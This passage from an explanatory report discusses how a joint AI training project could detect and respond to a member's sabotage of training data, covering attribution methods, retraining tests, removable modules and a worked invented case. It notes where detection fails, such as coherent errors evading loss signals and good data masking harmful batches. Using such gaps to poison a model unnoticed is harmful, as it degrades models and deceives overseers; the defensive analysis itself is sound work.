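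Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of such errors. The largest one they could correct was that most methods that follow the training path do not account for AdamW, the usual program for adjusting a model's parameters. AdamW bases each adjustment partly on earlier gradients, while these methods assume a simpler rule. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 and from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2 1B, at the highest learning rate they tried for each.

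Most of the remaining error came from treating curves as straight lines at each training step. This error grew with the learning rate, which sets the step size, and with the amount of training left. Documents used early in a run are therefore harder to trace than those used near the end.

Scores for individual documents may also apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of 512 tokens in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or training programs. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. So if a project repeated its analysis on a second model, the same documents probably wouldn't rank highest, even if the first analysis was correct.

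Results were more consistent for whole families of data. Across runs, worked examples and single sums made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of the most helpful 5% of blocks. They were just as common among the most harmful 5%, and their average scores were close to zero. Yet a model that continued training without the worked examples solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of text at random.

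An investigator who looked only at the most harmful blocks could therefore accuse the member that supplied the collection's most valuable data. Average scores would also be misleading, because they make the worked examples look irrelevant.

### Adding up a member's documents

The usual way to score a group of documents is to add up their individual scores, and Quirke and colleagues note that their methods assume this roughly works. The assumption fails when documents overlap. Suppose the melting-point model has eight readings of 100°C and two of 110°C. Its estimate is 102°C, and its loss on the true value is 2. The formula predicts that removing one bad reading would lower the loss by 1.6, so the sum for both is 3.2, even though the loss can't fall by more than 2.

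For good documents, the error is reversed. The summed scores predict that removing two of the correct readings would raise the loss by 0.8, but the real increase is 1.1. Heo and colleagues derive the term that the sum leaves out. It depends on how similarly each pair of documents affects the query, and omitting it causes this error whenever the loss curves upwards. For a contributor with many similar documents, summed scores would tend to exaggerate the harm done by bad data and understate the value of good data.

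Heo and colleagues tested the correction on groups of similar examples in small models, mostly for recognising images. The correlation between summed scores and the results of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero, and the correction raised it by up to 0.67. One member's documents may well also resemble each other, since they often share instruments, authors and templates.

The problem also appeared in a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of about 270,000 examples, using different methods to choose them. The model averaged 63.0% across seven tests when they chose examples at random, but only 57.3% when they chose the examples with the best individual scores. Its school mathematics score fell from 46.8% to 19.4%. The best-scoring examples were probably too similar to each other. When the selection method accounted for overlap between examples, the average was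 66.9%.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a total near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. They split groups of training images of handwritten digits into two clusters each, and in one group the clusters had opposite effects on the model's recognition of several digits. A member's total could likewise be near zero because its documents are harmless, or because good ones offset a damaging batch. A project would learn more by scoring each of a member's collections separately.

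### Simpler signals

Attribution may add little when methods that need less computation are available. Nautiyal planted mislabelled examples in a training set and tested how well different signals could find them. Nautiyal scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a mislabelled example above a correctly labelled one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Size of the example's gradient | 79.5% |
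| Influence of the example on itself, without H | 79.5% |
| Influence of the example on itself, TRAK version | 78.1% |
| Loss on the example | 70.5% |

The top two rows match because their methods produce the same ranking by definition. For planted backdoors, comparing the model's internal responses to different examples worked better than any version of attribution. Nautiyal also fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter model to judge film reviews, and no method's correlation with retraining exceeded about 0.07. The model could already do much of the task, so it hardly depended on any single example.

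An example's loss and gradient are both large when the model predicts it poorly, so these signals should work best on scattered errors. They would probably miss a coherent error that the model has learned, because the model would predict examples of it well.

Nautiyal also tried to identify whole sources, which is closer to what a joint project needs. The method ranked the sources behind tables of data such as loan records, and its first choice was correct 48% to 67% of the time. The method beat a simple baseline on three of four datasets. But those sources supplied different columns of a table, whereas members of a joint project supply different documents, often on the same subject.

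### Who runs the analysis

An accused member will want to check the result. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) classes data providers as outsiders who usually lack access to the model and the training details, so what they can check depends on what the developer discloses. In federated learning, by contrast, the project may be unable to check the member's work. If only the member can see its documents, it has to calculate their gradients itself, and the project would be relying on a suspect's figures.

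Different methods can also trace the same behaviour to different documents. According to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Members could prevent this by agreeing on the methods and queries before training starts, when nobody knows whom the results will favour.

They would also have to agree on what a high score proves. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which covers models for tabular data, treats a concentration of high scores in one source as supporting evidence only, and uses retraining to establish whether that source's data changed the model's behaviour.

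## Tests that change the data and retrain

A high attribution score is a reason to suspect a member's documents. To find out whether those documents weakened the model, a project has to train another model without them, or with other text in their place, and compare the results.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sets out what different kinds of evidence can show about training data. Attribution scores can support the claim that certain documents contributed to a behaviour. Reading those documents may suggest an explanation, such as a shared error, which becomes more credible if it correctly predicts new cases. Showing what a change to the data does requires a comparison that isolates that change. How the documents altered the model's internal workings is a separate question that a project doesn't have to answer before acting.

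Even a successful test does not confirm why the score changed. If a project replaces a member's toxicology documents and the score rises by three points after retraining, the old documents were less useful than the new ones. They may have been false, but they may also have been repetitive or badly formatted.

The result also depends on how the data is changed. Matlin and colleagues warn that removing documents, changing their weight and replacing them are different experiments, and that an estimate for one doesn't hold for the others. If a project removes a member's toxicology documents and adds nothing, the model trains on less toxicology text, so its toxicology score could fall even if many of the documents were wrong.

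Unlearning, which means further training to make a model forget selected content, takes less compute than retraining. Matlin and colleagues would use it only to screen suspects, because the forgotten behaviour can come back and the model can lose related knowledge.

### When deleting the suspects changes little

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution could find the documents that make a model produce toxic language. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the documents with influence functions, deleted the top-ranked ones and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by 33%, but the model also became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

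The rankings included many harmless documents, partly because common words such as "the" affected the scores. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens and subtracted each token's influence on harmless output. They selected 2% of the training tokens, from passages where high scores clustered, and penalised the model for predicting them. In four models with up to about a billion parameters, this cut toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5.

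The penalty trains the model to avoid the selected text, which deletion would not do. The penalty's success therefore doesn't show how toxic the model would have been if it had never seen that text.

A simpler method also worked better than the original deletions. The researchers used a toxicity classifier to find toxic documents and replaced them with clean ones. This reduced toxicity in the smallest model by 39%, with almost no loss of fluency. They measured toxicity with the same classifier, which biased the comparison in this method's favour.

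In a joint project, then, a deletion test with no effect doesn't clear a member. The attribution method may have picked the wrong documents, or other members' documents may teach the same error. Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining small models to check the attribution estimates before rejecting an explanation.

### What each test costs and shows

The table compares four tests for the earlier worked example, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The last three costs are shares of the $6.6 billion run that Abecassis and colleagues project, assuming that cost is proportional to the number of tokens. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of a small run, about 30 times smaller than the training of a 400-billion-parameter model.

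| Test | Approximate cost | What a difference would show | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train small models with and without the source | $250,000 per run | The source's effect on small models | Source labels, mixture shares, data order |
| Continue from a checkpoint with the source replaced | $6.6 million per 10 billion tokens | The source's effect on the full-size model late in training | The same, plus complete checkpoints |
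| Return missing data to the model | $6.6 million per 10 billion tokens | Whether the model lacked what the data teaches | Checkpoints, filter logs and the missing documents |
| Retrain without one contributor | Up to $6.6 billion per run | The effect of everything the member supplied | All source labels, data order and mixture decisions |

Developers already use small training runs to check new data sources. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company drew half the data for each run from a new source and half from a mixture it had used before. It also made training deterministic, so that repeating a run gives the same result, and traced sudden jumps in the loss to particular batches of text. It found corrupted text, formatting faults, heavy repetition and processing errors in a wide variety of sources, so such faults in a member's data would be weak evidence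 of sabotage.

Small runs can also rank sources wrongly. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same web dataset. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. Rankings of 23 datasets from small models trained with a very low learning rate had a correlation above 0.95 with rankings from carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

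Wang and colleagues ranked those datasets by loss on general text, which may not reveal damage in one field. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes such loss as a poor guide to benchmark scores, and small models' benchmark scores as noisy or no better than guessing. A project investigating toxicology should therefore measure small models' loss on sound toxicology text from another source. It can probably do this at a single model size, because Magnusson and colleagues found that eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better with the same amount of computation.

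Continuing training from a checkpoint of the large model avoids having to extrapolate from a small model's results. *Olmo 3* (Ai2, 2025) describes training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing it with a control trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. One set of quiz questions made from Reddit posts raised the MMLU score by 3 points over the control. For mathematics alone, Ai2 compared 25 sources in 80 short runs. An earlier Ai2 report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), says that 19 such runs used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full runs of the same training stage.

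An investigator needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the suspect documents. If those documents were in the mixture from the start, the run has no such checkpoint, but the previous year's model may serve. The text that replaces the documents has to cover the same field, or the investigator can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the quality of the documents or the amount of training on the subject.

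Returning missing data tests whether the model is weak because it never saw the material it needed. Rapid recovery, as in the Rust experiment, would support that explanation, especially if the same amount of familiar text on the subject helped less. The result wouldn't show whether a member had withheld the material or the project's own staff had discarded it. Slow recovery would be harder to interpret, since rare facts can take much longer to learn than a general skill.

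Retraining without one member's data is the most direct test of everything that member supplied, but a frontier project could hardly afford to do it even once. It is practical for small models, and *Watch and Learn* (2026) reports a test of this kind on small add-on modules for models that process images and text. With one training method, removing any single source lowered performance by 3.0 to 16.7 points, but how much a source helped depended on the method. As with attribution totals, a member's good data could mask the harm from one collection, so a project that suspects a particular collection should replace only that collection.

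### Keeping the comparison fair

The results of these tests are hard to interpret if anything besides the suspect data changes. Böther and colleagues restarted the training of a 1-billion-parameter model on different numbers of processors. With an ordinary data loader (the program that feeds text to the model), this changed the order of the documents and visibly altered the loss curve. The batches were identical and the curves overlapped when they used their own loader, Zephon.

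Data order is difficult to reconstruct after training. Loaders split long documents, combine short ones and hold some text back for later batches, so the content of each batch depends on the data before it. A checkpoint therefore has to save the held-back text along with the model's parameters. Deleting one member's documents could also move all the later documents into different batches, so an investigator should instead replace each one with a document of the same length.

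The project also needs a record of its own mixture decisions. In *Olmo 3*, a model trained on a mixture weighted towards question answering scored 11.9 on programming, while one trained on the final mixture, drawn from the same pool of sources, scored 31.2. That difference is more than three times the fall in the case below. Without this record, an investigator might blame a contributor for a choice that the project's own staff made.

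### Modules that can be removed

A project can run some of these tests with much less computation if it keeps each member's influence in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built this way at Ai2. Each data owner receives a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text, freezes the shared parameters and trains an additional module on its own data, so the owners don't have to pool their data. The finished model combines the modules, and a router chooses which ones process each token.

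The researchers simulated seven private collections, including news, code and academic papers. Adding the seven modules raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller comparison, a model with three added modules averaged 47.8, while an ordinary model trained on pooled data with the same computing power averaged 46.3. A model trained on all the pooled data with twice the computing power reached 51.5.

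When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news, but its other scores barely changed. A joint project could run the same comparison for each member's module without retraining. If removing a module raised the cyber-defence score, that would be good evidence that the module was doing harm.

But the test applies to the module and not directly to the data, so a member with good documents could still do badly if it trained its module poorly. Combining modules can also make the model worse at some tasks. The full model scored 17.2 on programming, while the code module alone scored 21.0. A project also can't remove faults in the public model this way. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) similarly notes that separate modules contain only newly trained abilities and don't erase what the shared model already knows.

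Separate modules have other drawbacks. A version with three modules, including the public one, needed 2.5 times as much computing per answer as an ordinary model. *FlexMoRE* (2026) proposes smaller modules to reduce this. The combined model can also leak some private text. In tests on 10,000 mathematics documents, Shi and colleagues recovered 0.7% from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on the collection. According to *MetaMoE* (2026), FlexOlmo's router also reveals a numerical summary of each owner's private data.

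### Five members and a six-point drop

Suppose five members, A to E, train a new joint model every year. Last year's model scored 74% on a cyber defence test and this year's scores 68%. The drop remains after the project regrades both sets of answers, repeats the test with new secret questions and compares the last few checkpoints.

The staff next compare what each member sent with what the model was trained on. The table shows the amount of cyber-defence text in billions of tokens. All the numbers are invented. Last year's filters removed almost nothing.

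| Member | Sent last year | Sent this year | Left after this year's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 41 |

The total sent is unchanged, but the table shows three possible causes. The project's filters removed 9 billion tokens of A's data, B sent 6 billion fewer tokens than before, and D added 6 billion tokens of new material.

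The project's staff discarded documents in which more than 20% of the content was numbers, the same rule Ai2 used on the scientific documents for Olmo 3. The rule removed A's network logs and technical reports. If the project had recorded only the text it used, A would appear to have cut its contribution by almost half.

To test the filter, the staff continue training this year's model on 5 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of A's discarded documents. The score rises to 71%. It rises to 69% in a control that replaces the discarded documents with familiar cyber-defence text from C and E. The discarded documents therefore add 2 points beyond the effect of extra training on the subject.

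This year's model has already learned from D's new material, so the staff start from last year's model instead. They train it on 5 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of D's new documents, and it scores 70%. With text from C and E in place of D's documents, it scores 74%.

They run each version three times. If the standard deviation across repeated runs is 0.5 points, each comparison has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The 12 runs use 120 billion tokens and cost about $80 million, 1.2% of the cost of the original training.

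The test showed that D's new documents can damage a model, but not how much of the six-point drop they caused, because they made up half of the text in the test and only 0.06% in the real run. Training small models from scratch, some with D's documents at their real share and others with sound text in their place, could show whether the documents still do harm at that share. If they do, the project will have causal evidence against the collection, but still no reliable way to divide the six points among A's, B's and D's data.

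The inquiry into B stalls sooner because the project has no copy of the missing documents to test. B says that security rules prevent it from sharing them. Another member might have similar material, or B could train a FlexOlmo-style module on its documents and share only the module. If the module raised the score, the project would know that the missing data mattered, but B's reason for withholding it could still be genuine.

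Poor records could hinder the inquiry in other ways. If the staff had merged D's documents with C's and removed the labels, they could show that the combined collection did harm but not which contributor sent the harmful part. If they had deleted last year's model, they would have to rely on small runs. And if they had also changed the mixture this year, they would need to test that change separately before blaming anyone's data.

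### From cause to intent

Suppose specialists read D's new collection and find that it consistently lists the wrong software versions as safe. An employee could have planted the error, or a faulty conversion program could have shifted one column of a table. The documents would damage the model in the same way in either case, so further retraining can't distinguish sabotage from negligence.

Evidence about intent has to come from D's records and staff. If D's own security agency used a correct version while the project received the false one, sabotage would become much more likely. A copy from before the project existed with the same error would suggest an honest mistake. Edit histories and emails could show who changed the documents, and whether anyone had warned D about the error before it sent them.

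A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this evidence could matter. Suppose 5% of harmful collections come from sabotage and the rest from negligence. Investigators then discover that D had kept a corrected version for itself, which they would expect in 60% of sabotage cases and 3% of negligence cases. The probability of sabotage becomes

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.51

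That would justify a serious investigation but fall well short of proof. D might have corrected its own copy later and forgotten to tell the project. Even proof that an employee planted the error wouldn't show that D's government had ordered it.

D may also refuse to open its records, possibly for legitimate security reasons. The members would do better to agree on inspection rights and attribution methods before training starts.

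### Repair without settling blame

The project can repair the model without knowing why D's documents were wrong. It can restore A's discarded documents, remove D's new collection from future training and try to replace B's missing data. It can correct the existing model by training it further on sound text, then retest it on practical tasks as well as facts.

This would be easier if the rules let the project remove any collection after a failed test without finding anyone at fault. Members could accept the removal without admitting sabotage, and honest members would have less reason to hide mistakes. The project could also test D's next contribution more thoroughly while D's intent is still unresolved.

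Repair reduces the reward for sabotage, but not to zero. In the earlier example with invented values, the saboteur's net gain was 3 before subtracting the expected loss from exposure. If the project repairs 70% of the damage for everyone, that gain falls to 0.9, and sabotage is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds 2.25%, instead of 7.5%. But if the members agreed never to investigate intent, that chance would be close to zero, and sabotage could still be worthwhile even for the smaller gain.
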